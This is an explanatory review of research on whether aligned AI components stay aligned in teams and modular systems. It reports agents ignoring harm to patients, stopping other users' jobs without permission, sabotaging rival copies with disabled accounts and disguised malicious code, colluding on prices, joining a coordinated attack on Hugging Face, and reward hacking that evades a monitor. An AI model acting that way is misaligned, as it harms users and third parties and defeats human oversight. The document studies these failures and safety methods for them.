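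A second task was to build a news recommender that attracted many views but recommended little misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other models. A small gap on one task therefore did not predict a small gap on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents noticed the harm but ignored it, explained it away, or left it to another agent.

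Averaged over the five models, single agents' programs caught more cases than the teams' programs, by about 24 points. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the gap to 4 points, so these three behaviours accounted for 84% of it. On the news task they accounted for only 16% of the gap, which could be chance. The behaviours weren't assigned at random, so even the 84% doesn't prove that they caused the gap. The model that read the transcripts also had each program's score in advance, although it had to support every judgment with a quotation.

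The experiments with different kinds of team are better evidence about causes, because Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the kind of team themselves. The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the basic team, in percentage points.

| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 59.5 | 35.7 | 34.8 |
| Team with a group chat | 54.2 | 15.9 | −2.8 |
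| Team with a safety document | 53.5 | 15.8 | 7.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 78.9 | 23.1 | 37.6 |
| Team with both document and lead | 84.2 | 29.0 | 36.1 |

The safety lead was one of the coders, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the project manager wrote before dividing up the work. It seems to have helped by making the coders more cautious, and it didn't lead to more testing. Having agents review one another's modules didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either.

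The single agent is only a rough standard of alignment. A program that treated everyone would get a perfect safety score but ignore the budget that people had also asked for. Still, if the best arrangement caught 84.2 percentage points more cases than the basic Mythos Preview teams, the basic teams must have caught less than 16% on average, because no team can catch more than 100%. A hospital is unlikely to want such a low rate.

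*Aligning AI Teams* builds on *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by several of the same researchers. The earlier study used the sepsis and news tasks, plus a task in which simulated consulting firms wrote business proposals, some for ethically dubious projects. With Opus 4.1, single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than the firms' on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents also refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded.

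Some members of the simulated firms objected. Their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them, so the agent writing the proposal heard mainly from members who had raised no concerns. An inspector who interviewed the objectors would have found nothing wrong with them. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work, which may help explain why review had so little effect in the later study.

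Shen and colleagues then replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics gap fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in consulting and from 0.154 to 0.007 on the sepsis task. On the news task, single agents and teams improved by the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.142. Two OpenAI models showed no clear gap, but one of them, GPT-4.1, scored poorly even alone, so its score had little room to fall in a team. The improvement on the sepsis task may not have lasted, since Srinivasan and colleagues found large gaps with later Opus models. However, their teams had somewhat different rules, and they tested only Claude models.

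### Agents that work for different people

The agents in those teams at least had the same task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied four settings in which agents each served a different person but shared something limited. In the first, researchers' agents shared an AI computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, programmers' agents shared the machines that test code before a release. In the third, patients' agents shared a fully booked clinic calendar. In the fourth, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip.

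For comparison, a single coordinator served everyone. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could communicate. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible, and the third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient they displaced got a new one.

| | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
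| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation budget | 64% | 30% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator fulfilled it about twice as often as the separate assistants did.

The causes varied. As teams sharing the computation budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The personal assistants often ordered before reading their messages. Across four models, the ordering agent had been sent the special request in at least 94% of completed orders, but could see it when ordering in only 47% to 67% of them. In the clinic, many Opus 5 agents had all the facts about an urgent patient and still booked a later day. They succeeded more often, 81% of the time, when they couldn't message one another.

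The remedies varied too. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues changed the agents themselves by giving them all the same extra instructions, such as to insist on a same-day appointment. Success with Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's rate. For the personal assistants, they changed the interface by blocking any order until the agent had read its messages. When they reran failed attempts with Opus 5, 73.1% succeeded with the block, compared with 45.5% without it.

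Most of these results provide little evidence about whether individually aligned models stay aligned as a group, because the agents weren't meant to be aligned with the same people. It is also unclear what an aligned group would do. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually completed more valuable work, but the interference hurt the users whose jobs the agents stopped.

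However, some of the behaviour was bad by any standard. In more than half of the personal-assistant runs with Claude models, an AI judge flagged an agent for making a claim about someone that the agent's information didn't support. Nobody had checked the judge's ratings against human judgments.

Direct conflict produced worse behaviour in an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first didn't know about one another. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised malicious code as someone else's. Each copy was pursuing the goal it had received, but few users would want their agent to attack a colleague's agent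 to achieve it. On Christiano's definition, these agents probably weren't aligned even with their own users.

### The same agents in a different order

Keeping the agents fixed and changing only how they interact would give cleaner evidence about the effect of arrangement. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. Four agents, playing a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager, considered loan applications one after another. Each saw what the earlier ones had written, and the last made the decision. The order of the agents changed, while the model, the instructions and the 5,760 invented applications stayed the same.

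Across the 24 possible orders, the share of approved applications ranged from 36.4% to 95.4% with a small Llama model and from 71.5% to 93.2% with one more than 20 times as large. These figures are from an appendix, and the main text also gives narrower ranges. Approval was lowest when the risk manager went first.

Bajaj and colleagues' data support the claim that nobody can predict a group's decisions from its members alone, which is weaker than their conclusion that alignment does not compose. They measured how many loans the group approved, and they say they weren't looking for a single correct lending policy. They also didn't establish that any of the agents was aligned. They deliberately gave the four roles different priorities, and changing the order of the roles changed who set the tone and who had the final say. A committee led by its most cautious member will probably be cautious,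 but that doesn't make it misaligned.

The weaker claim still matters for classification because, if one order produced acceptable decisions and another didn't, labels on the four agents couldn't determine whether the group was aligned.

The results are a poor fit for the paper's title, which also says that safety depends on arrangement and not on model size. Order had a much smaller effect in the large Llama model. When the four agents instead voted separately and a fifth acted as judge, the small model approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores and all the others, which made the assessment nearly useless. In the same arrangement, the large model distinguished between applicants better, approving 75% of those with low scores and 90% of those with high ones.

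### Risks that exist only between models

Some failures occur only in groups of models. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) defines an emergent systemic risk as a property of a group that arises from how the models interact, cannot be observed by testing them individually, and makes the system less safe, reliable or accountable.

One scheme sorts the risks of interaction between models by scale. When a few models exchange messages, one may treat another's output as an instruction and pass it on, or the meaning of a key term may drift as each model paraphrases the last. Among dozens or hundreds of models, similar training may lead to a false consensus. A whole network may collude or split into hostile camps. The scheme is conceptual, without experiments of its own. It also includes some risks that don't require a group, such as flattery and pretending to be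 aligned, which a single model can do with a human user.

Anthropic tested some of these risks. In one experiment, between three and eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount, and each agent aimed to maximise its own profit. When they could communicate privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't, they used a public price list to match one another's prices to the penny. No test of a single seller could have revealed this, because the seller would have had no others to collude with.

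To test for false consensus, Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, and the decisive facts for the better option were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with between 17% and 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

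Copies of one model also tend to choose the same strategy at the same time. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, and they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One agent doing this would probably have been a minor nuisance, but in one run the agents together sent 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted.

### Faulty parts or a faulty arrangement?

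Someone who thinks alignment composes can reply that the agents in these studies were never aligned, and that their faults only showed when they were in a group. A person who behaves honestly until their friends start cheating had a weak character all along. Similarly, an agent that sees a program failing dying patients and says nothing, because the bug is in someone else's module, is itself flawed. Großmann, who doubts that alignment composes, admits that none of the group studies he cites, including those by Shen and Bajaj, establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand.

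METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident that fits this reading well. OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents posted on the board and about 700 took part in the attack. Großmann quotes one agent that recognised the attack was outside its task but continued, partly because it saw "peers doing it". That agent might not have continued on its own, but an aligned agent would have stopped even with its peers taking part.

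Experiments that change the model but keep the arrangement also support this reading. In Anthropic's experiment, where three copies of a model fought over the program, most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Two of the three gaps that Shen and colleagues had found with Opus 4.1 nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5.

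But experiments that change the arrangement instead of the model can be just as successful. Appointing a safety lead raised the sepsis detection rate of Mythos Preview teams by nearly 79 percentage points. The fault seems to lie in the combination, as with the household robot's mismatched planner and value model.

It is also hard to say what a fault-free component would do. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, because an agent that exceeds its task may cause harm. The personal assistants in *Worse Together* often undid one another's edits, and those groups would have benefited from agents that stayed within their tasks. The sepsis teams, however, needed at least one agent to go beyond its task. If the same habit is a fault in one team and a virtue in another, an agent can be labelled aligned or unaligned only in a particular context.

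The reply also risks becoming true by definition. If every group failure is taken as proof that some member was misaligned, no experiment could show aligned members forming a misaligned group. To make the claim testable, researchers would have to decide in advance which tests, including group tests, an agent must pass to count as aligned, and then put it in a new kind of group. Existing results suggest that this would be demanding. Mythos Preview's teams did almost as well as a single agent on the news task but far worse on the sepsis task, even though Wentworth's exception for capable parts might suggest that the best model would coordinate best.

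### Harms that no single system causes

The idea of a hidden fault is least convincing when each system's behaviour would be acceptable even on close inspection. Großmann gives the example of predictive policing, which Ensign and colleagues studied in 2018. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police have recorded 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. A program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, and the officers record five more there that week. The count is now 16 to 10, so the patrol goes back, and the gap keeps growing. Every record is accurate and every decision follows the available evidence, but the second district never gets a patrol.

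Other harms become possible only when enough small pieces of help add up. A group of hackers might give up on a target because it runs on unfamiliar software. If an AI system explains the software, helps them read its logs and adapts existing code, each answer may be acceptable by itself, but together the answers can make the attack possible. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) found that people can misuse models in combination even when each one is safe on its own, so developers can't fully prevent this by testing models separately.

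The time and effort an action takes can also limit how often people do it. Anyone could always send a public body hundreds of objections to a plan, but few people had the time. If thousands of residents each have an assistant that writes one reasonable objection, the office that must read them all may stop functioning, even though no assistant has done anything that its user or most other people would object to.

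An assistant can be aligned and still fail to foresee the flood, because it would have to know what thousands of other assistants were about to do. If it held back while the others didn't, it would only silence its own user. Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox* compares an AI model to a bank teller who follows every rule while unknowingly processing one step of a fraud. Banks don't expect tellers to detect every such scheme. They also have alarms for unusual patterns of transactions, which can reveal a fraud that no teller could see.

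Großmann doubts that aligning the group instead of its members would be enough. Even a perfectly coordinated group of assistants would have to deal with courts, markets and other groups, and the same problem could arise in those dealings.

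## Can alignment be built and checked module by module?

Even if alignment depends on how parts fit together, developers have good practical reasons to work on one module at a time. Different teams can work in parallel, and a tester can examine a small part more thoroughly than a large system. Several plans for safe AI rely on such division. Some divide the work among many AI systems, and others divide the weights of a single network. The plans also differ in how well each part has to behave.

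### Dividing the work into services, roles and steps

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that advanced AI could take the form of many services instead of a single mind. One service might translate documents, another might design bridges, and others might develop new services. Together they could do whatever people want from a general AI agent. Each would have a limited task, and the collection wouldn't need a goal of its own.

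Drexler gives several reasons why such a collection needn't behave like one big agent. There is no standard way to add up the preferences of several agents. Services can work against one another, as when one proposes a plan and another looks for flaws in it. A user who distrusts one service can consult its competitor. A service that is a fixed function can't bargain with other services or change its behaviour to suit them.

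The plan assumes that each service pursues only its task and that services don't collude, but it allows that harmless services can combine harmfully. Drexler expects perverse interactions between services to be routine, and takes seriously the possibility that they could accidentally produce a dangerous agent. The hope is that researchers would run into such problems often enough to become good at handling them.

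*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS), objects that the report neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. The report had given the critic the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. If the translator, the bridge designer and the reviewer of the bridge design are all one model with different instructions, they may all have the same hidden fault.

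Drexler's later "open agency" model accounts for language models and divides a project into roles. Suppose a family wants a bigger kitchen. Some models propose plans and others criticise them, which helps the family choose. AI agents then carry out small tasks, such as ordering the tiles, within a budget and a deadline, while other systems monitor the work. Drexler stresses that these are roles, not systems, so very capable models could fill any or all of them.

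Open agency requires less of its parts than the services plan does. Drexler expects separate roles, small steps and readable plans to make imperfect alignment methods more effective and failures less catastrophic. But the critics and monitors have to be independent enough to catch mistakes that the proposers miss. The votes of Kohli's nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes, which suggests that such independence is hard to achieve with language models. Developers can at least measure how often two models make the same mistake, which is easier than measuring either model's goals.

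The research organisation Ought divided work into even smaller pieces in its *Factored Cognition* project, which explored whether people could solve difficult problems by combining small contributions from workers who don't know the big picture. To build a system this way, developers write a "recipe", a program that breaks a task into small, mostly independent steps. Ought contrasts such systems, in which people supervise each step of the reasoning, with systems trained only on final results.

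The plan assumes that the task can be divided and that someone can judge each step without seeing the rest. Both assumptions hold for some tasks. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* reports that GPT-3, an early language model, could solve toy arithmetic problems in steps when it couldn't solve each one in a single step. In one of Ought's experiments, participants could tell some valid arguments about a film review from invalid ones, even though each person saw only one step of an argument. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether harder thinking divides as neatly.

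Even when a task can be divided into steps, someone has to check the overall procedure as well as each step. A procedure for planning a dinner party might be to list the guests' allergies, list the ingredients of each dish and cross out every dish that could make a guest ill. A worker could do each step perfectly and still serve a harmful dish to a guest who accepted the invitation late, because no step updates the guest list.

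### Confining an ability to chosen weights

A trained network has no recipe, but developers can create some divisions in it during training. Normally, each training example changes weights throughout the network. Gradient routing, a method from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, limits which parts of the network an example can change. In its simplest form, the rule for each weight is:

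change in weight = −(step size) × (gradient) × (mask)

A weight's gradient is the rate at which the model's error would rise if the weight increased. The mask is 1 if the training example may change the weight and 0 if it may not. With a step size of 0.1 and a gradient of 2, an article about viruses would change a weight reserved for virology by −0.2 but would not change a general weight. After training, the developer can delete the reserved weights, which ideally removes the model's knowledge of virology.

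Developers could get a similar result by leaving out every article about virology, but they would have to find them all. Gradient routing seems to work better when some articles are missed. Cloud and colleagues trained one network to handle the word "California" at a single position in its activations, and it came to associate related words, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", with the same position. They call this absorption. Once some weights have started to specialise in a subject, they also pick up much of what the model learns about it from unlabelled examples.

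Later versions of the method work on more realistic material. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and confined its knowledge of biology to some of those weights. Confining it slowed the model's learning of other subjects by about 6%. After they deleted the biology weights, the model needed 92 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text to return to a normal level. A model that had learned biology in the usual way and then gone through a standard unlearning procedure needed only 13 million.

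In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a single model removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Since each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run could provide 16 versions of the model. In models with up to 5 billion weights, switching off a module worked about as well as training a separate model without data on that subject.

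Absorption seemed to help here too. When half of the training data had no labels, switching off the modules reduced the model's performance on the removed subjects to what an ordinary model reaches after 60% of its training. Leaving only the labelled examples out of the training data reduced it to the 85% level. Both figures are well above zero, probably because general knowledge of language helps with any subject.

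Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible when the abilities developers want to remove overlap a lot with those they want to keep. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, which is when developers do much of their alignment work.

Separating knowledge in this way does not separate values. A model without knowledge of virology can't help anyone design a virus, whatever its goals. But the module that contains this knowledge isn't unaligned, since vaccine researchers need the same knowledge. Removing the module makes the system less dangerous without improving its goals.

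Two experiments come closer to separating goals. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost, and used routing to create one module for reaching the diamond and another for reaching the ghost. With only the diamond module in use, the agent headed for the diamond, even when the training process could seldom check which of the two the agent had reached.

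The other experiment, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), confined reward hacking in a language model. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a trick that the developers didn't intend. The model, Qwen3-8B, solved number puzzles and had to return both its solution and the code that would test it. It could cheat by returning a test that any answer would pass, or by deleting the rule that it could use each number only once. An automatic monitor could detect only the first trick.

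When Ward and colleagues penalised the model for every trick the monitor caught, it gave up the first trick but used the second in about 26% of its answers. They then tried routing, which let any answer the monitor flagged change only a removable set of weights. The model cheated in up to 38% of its answers during training. After they deleted the removable weights, it almost never cheated, and the share of puzzles it solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

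Ward and colleagues also trained a larger model on examples of programming work, half of which involved cheating. They labelled only a fifth of the cheating examples. The trained model didn't cheat on any of 99 test tasks even when they told it to, whereas the model without this training cheated on about 30%. They point out that ignoring such an instruction may not be desirable. Without the instruction, most methods produced little cheating, and routing had no clear advantage.

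A tendency to cheat resembles a value more than knowledge of viruses does. But routing it into removable weights works only if the monitor catches some of the cheating and what those weights learn from the caught cases carries over to the rest. A deceptively aligned model that behaved well throughout training would give the monitor nothing to flag, so its hidden objective could develop anywhere in the network. Routing can also remove useful skills, because answers the monitor doesn't flag change both sets of weights.

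### What safety engineers learned about parts

Engineers were building dangerous systems out of parts long before AI developers were. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety is a property of a whole system and that reliable parts don't guarantee it, since many accidents happen without any part failing.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in this way in 1999. According to investigators, the most likely cause was a brief signal from the touchdown sensors, triggered when the lander's legs unfolded. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs, sensors and computer may all have been in working order, but the software relied on a false assumption about the sensors.

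Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It divides a system into controllers, the things they control, and the commands and feedback that pass between them, rather than by function into a part that perceives and a part that plans. People can be controllers too. In the household, the parents control the robot and the robot controls the oven, with feedback from a camera and a thermometer.

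The analysis starts from a harm to prevent, such as a kitchen fire. For each command, the analyst then asks how it could contribute to that harm. STPA lists four ways, which for the robot and the oven might be:

- The robot doesn't give a necessary command, such as switching the oven off when the family goes out.
- It gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances, such as heating the oven with a plastic bowl inside.
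- It gives a command at the wrong time, such as heating the oven before it has looked inside.
- It stops too soon or continues too long, such as leaving the oven on overnight.

The analyst then works out how each could happen. For example, the camera can't see through the oven door, so the robot may treat the oven as empty because it was empty yesterday. The analyst therefore requires the robot to look inside just before heating the oven. Nobody would have found this requirement by inspecting the planner alone, because the danger comes from a gap in the feedback.

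STPA produces requirements for individual parts, but it derives them from a harm the whole system could cause. Someone who sorts components into aligned and unaligned starts from the parts instead, and may never consider the oven door. The safety lead who improved the sepsis programs was, in Leveson's terms, an extra controller with feedback about the whole program and the authority to change it.

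### Certifying a part under stated assumptions

The lander's software relied on an assumption that its designers hadn't checked. Around 1980, computer scientists developed assume-guarantee reasoning to make such assumptions explicit in programs that run side by side. A certificate for a part has the form "if the inputs satisfy A, the outputs will satisfy G". Engineers can combine certified parts soundly if every assumption is met by another part's guarantee or by an established fact about the surroundings.

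The parts also must not rely on one another in a circle. If a robot has to go slowly whenever a child does, and the child has to go slowly whenever the robot does, both can go at full speed without breaking either rule. Engineers can often break the circle by making each rule depend on what the other party did a moment earlier, and by checking that both start slowly.

Suppose the household robot is carrying hot tea, and must never bring the cup within 30 cm of a toddler. Two modules share the work:

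- The world model guarantees that its estimate of the toddler's position is never wrong by more than 20 cm.
- The planner guarantees that the cup stays at least 50 cm from the estimated position. If the estimate is never wrong by more than 20 cm, the planner's certificate says that the toddler is safe.

The planner's assumption matches the world model's guarantee, so the certificates fit together:

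distance from cup to toddler ≥ (distance from cup to estimate) − (error in estimate) ≥ 50 − 20 = 30 cm

The world model's guarantee also depends on the toddler moving no faster than 1 metre per second. Its camera takes five pictures a second, and the world model treats the toddler as standing still between pictures. At 1 metre per second, the toddler moves 20 cm between pictures. After the grandfather buys the toddler a scooter, the toddler can go faster than that and move more than 20 cm.

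| Toddler's top speed | Largest error in estimate | Closest the cup could come |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 metre per second | 20 cm | 30 cm |
| 2 metres per second | 40 cm | 10 cm |
| 2.5 metres per second | 50 cm | 0 cm |

Nothing inside the robot has changed, and the planner still keeps the cup 50 cm from the estimated position. The certificate has failed because it relied on a fact about the toddler that is no longer true. At a scooter speed of 2 metres per second, an engineer could fix this by doubling the camera's speed, which brings the error back to 20 cm, or by widening the planner's margin to 70 cm. Either repair would work, so there is no point in arguing about which module was unsafe.

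The error must also stay below the bound in every case, not just on average. A planner that compares thousands of routes can exploit the world model's rare mistakes, much as Garrabrant's plan suggester exploits a weak checker. A route straight past the toddler is short, and a bad prediction can make it look safe. The better the planner is at finding short routes, the stricter the guarantee it needs from the world model.

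Even when every assumption holds, the certificate covers only the distance between a cup and a child. A robot that refused to carry anything would meet the requirement, and so would one that stole from the household but kept well away from the child.

### Proofs and certificates for AI

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar method for AI alignment. It starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can examine every possible AI and always decide correctly whether its outputs meet a given standard, unless the standard is trivial. The paper concludes that developers should stop trying to verify arbitrary AI systems and instead build new ones entirely from parts proven to have the desired property, joined by operations proven to preserve it.

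This argument is valid, and it is useful for some properties. A single layer of a neural network always finishes computing, and so does any finite stack of layers. But a loop can remove this guarantee. An agent that keeps calling a language model until the model's output marks the job as done may run forever, even though each call finishes. The developer can restore the guarantee with a counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of calls.

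For alignment, Melo and colleagues assume that a judge function already exists, which takes an input and an output and returns "true" or "false". A filter can then replace any output that the judge rejects with one that it accepts. The filtered system is certain to satisfy the judge, but the judge has to contain everything people want. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and leave it to others. They also say that making a system halt only makes its alignment possible to check in principle, and doesn't make the system aligned.

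A judge that evaluates one output at a time might also let the robot fill the bath and later let it open the bathroom door for the baby, since each action is usually fine. To reject the second action, the judge would need information about the first.

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) deals with joint effects directly. Each component has conditions it must always satisfy and rules about how it may change, and it votes for or against each proposed change. Each component also has a parent with its own conditions. A joint change can go ahead only if every component votes for it and the result satisfies the parent's conditions. A component can also act alone if its immediate parent allows it.

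This would have helped the two robots that each poured a kettle of hot water into the baby's bath. Suppose their parent requires the water to stay below 38°C. If both robots propose to pour, the parent calculates that the water would reach 41°C and blocks the change. If one robot pours alone and the other asks permission afterwards, the parent refuses the second kettle for the same reason.

Gopinath proves that these checks together establish that the whole hierarchy meets the specification at the top, however many levels it has. The theorem requires every component at the bottom to keep its rules and meet its specification. Every parent's conditions must also hold whatever its components may do, and be strict enough to ensure that the parent meets its own specification. Checking a parent requires only the specifications of the components directly below it, not their inner workings. Lean,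 a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theorem.

Gopinath also has an answer to the robot that refuses to carry anything. A specification should contain both the behaviours that a system must be capable of and the behaviours that it may produce:

required behaviours ⊆ possible behaviours ⊆ permitted behaviours

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. If "delivers the tea" is a required behaviour, a robot that can only refuse fails on the left-hand side. The main theorem covers the right-hand side. Engineers have to show separately that the robot can deliver the tea, which still doesn't guarantee that it ever will.

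The certified property is still narrower than alignment. Gopinath says that a certificate covers only what the specification expresses, under its stated assumptions, and that people and institutions have to choose the specification. The plan to have many copies of Lean check an AI system's actions as it runs is still a proposal. Engineers would have to show that the running system matches the mathematical model, and a broken thermometer in the bath would make the two differ.

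The Composable Assurance Framework, from *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026), is less strict about proof and closer to how companies build software. It attaches to each component a contextual label that a computer can read and check. The label lists a property, its measured value, the evidence for it and the context of the measurement. One example gives an image classifier's accuracy under a particular kind of attack as 85%, along with the type of network, the set of images and the software version.

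Rules then combine the records. In an illustrative case, a chatbot looks up facts in 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate, and its developers add 2,000 that are 80% accurate. The framework calculates the accuracy of the whole collection:

(8,000 × 95% + 2,000 × 80%) / 10,000 = 92%

That is correct for the documents but not necessarily for the answers. If users ask mainly about the new material, the chatbot will draw on documents that are only 80% accurate. A similar problem occurs in Zhao's case study, where users' questions shift after the chatbot's release to subjects that its documents cover poorly, and its error rate rises from 2% to 5%. The framework doesn't predict this, but it monitors the live system and automatically restores an earlier version.

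Other rules depend on how the components' failures are related. For a group of models that vote, Zhao suggests that the accuracy of the weakest member might be a cautious estimate of the group's accuracy under attack, but the group can do worse than that. Suppose three models each classify 60% of images correctly. If all three are right on the same 40% of images, and exactly one is right on each of the others, the majority is right only 40% of the time. Three models with the same individual accuracies could also form a much more accurate group.

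The calculation mostly leaves out alignment. Zhao says value alignment is hard to measure simply, and proposes that the system should go ahead only after a human expert has reviewed it and signed a statement. That seems sensible, but it means the framework automatically combines measurements of things like accuracy and robustness, while a person judges whether the chatbot as a whole is aligned.

### What a modular plan has to supply

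These methods can still make modular work much safer if developers specify the interfaces properly. Besides the data format, developers have to specify whether high scores from a value model are good, and how large the errors in a world model can be, so that the planner can use both correctly. When the parts are language models, developers should also specify which messages the receiver may treat as instructions. The hardest thing to specify is how far one part may rely on another to be honest, since no one has a reliable test for honesty.

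A label should also state the context in which it applies. For the tea-carrying planner, "keeps the cup 30 cm from anyone whose position the world model estimates to within 20 cm" is a better label than "safe", because the next engineer can see what to check. But the list of assumptions will probably never be complete, since few engineers would have thought of the scooter.

Developers therefore have to test the assembled system too, which can take many trials. If a robot makes a dangerous mistake at random in one trip out of 1,000, the chance that it completes 3,000 trips without one is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a team needs about 3,000 realistic trips to be 95% confident of catching such a fault. Good certificates for the modules can help the team decide where to look for faults, but the assembled system still needs testing. Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out a module that behaves well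 only when it detects a test.

Changing one module can force developers to repeat most of their checks. A system of eight modules with three versions of each has 24 module versions to certify, but 3⁸ = 6,561 possible combinations. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that when developers train a language model on one subject after another, later training in mathematics and programming can erode earlier safety training. Giving each subject its own module, which the paper calls an expert, prevents this. But the experts are built around a shared model, and upgrading that model currently means retraining all of them.

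Zhao's framework saves work by rechecking only the parts downstream of a change. This is safe if information flows in one direction, from the documents to the chatbot to the answer. In a robot, information flows in a loop, because the planner's choices determine what the cameras see. Suppose an engineer installs a new planner that can send the robot into the garden. The planner is downstream of the world model, so the world model keeps its certificate, but it has never had to estimate the position of a toddler behind a hedge. The engineer would have to test the world model again, even though it hasn't changed, or keep the robot indoors.
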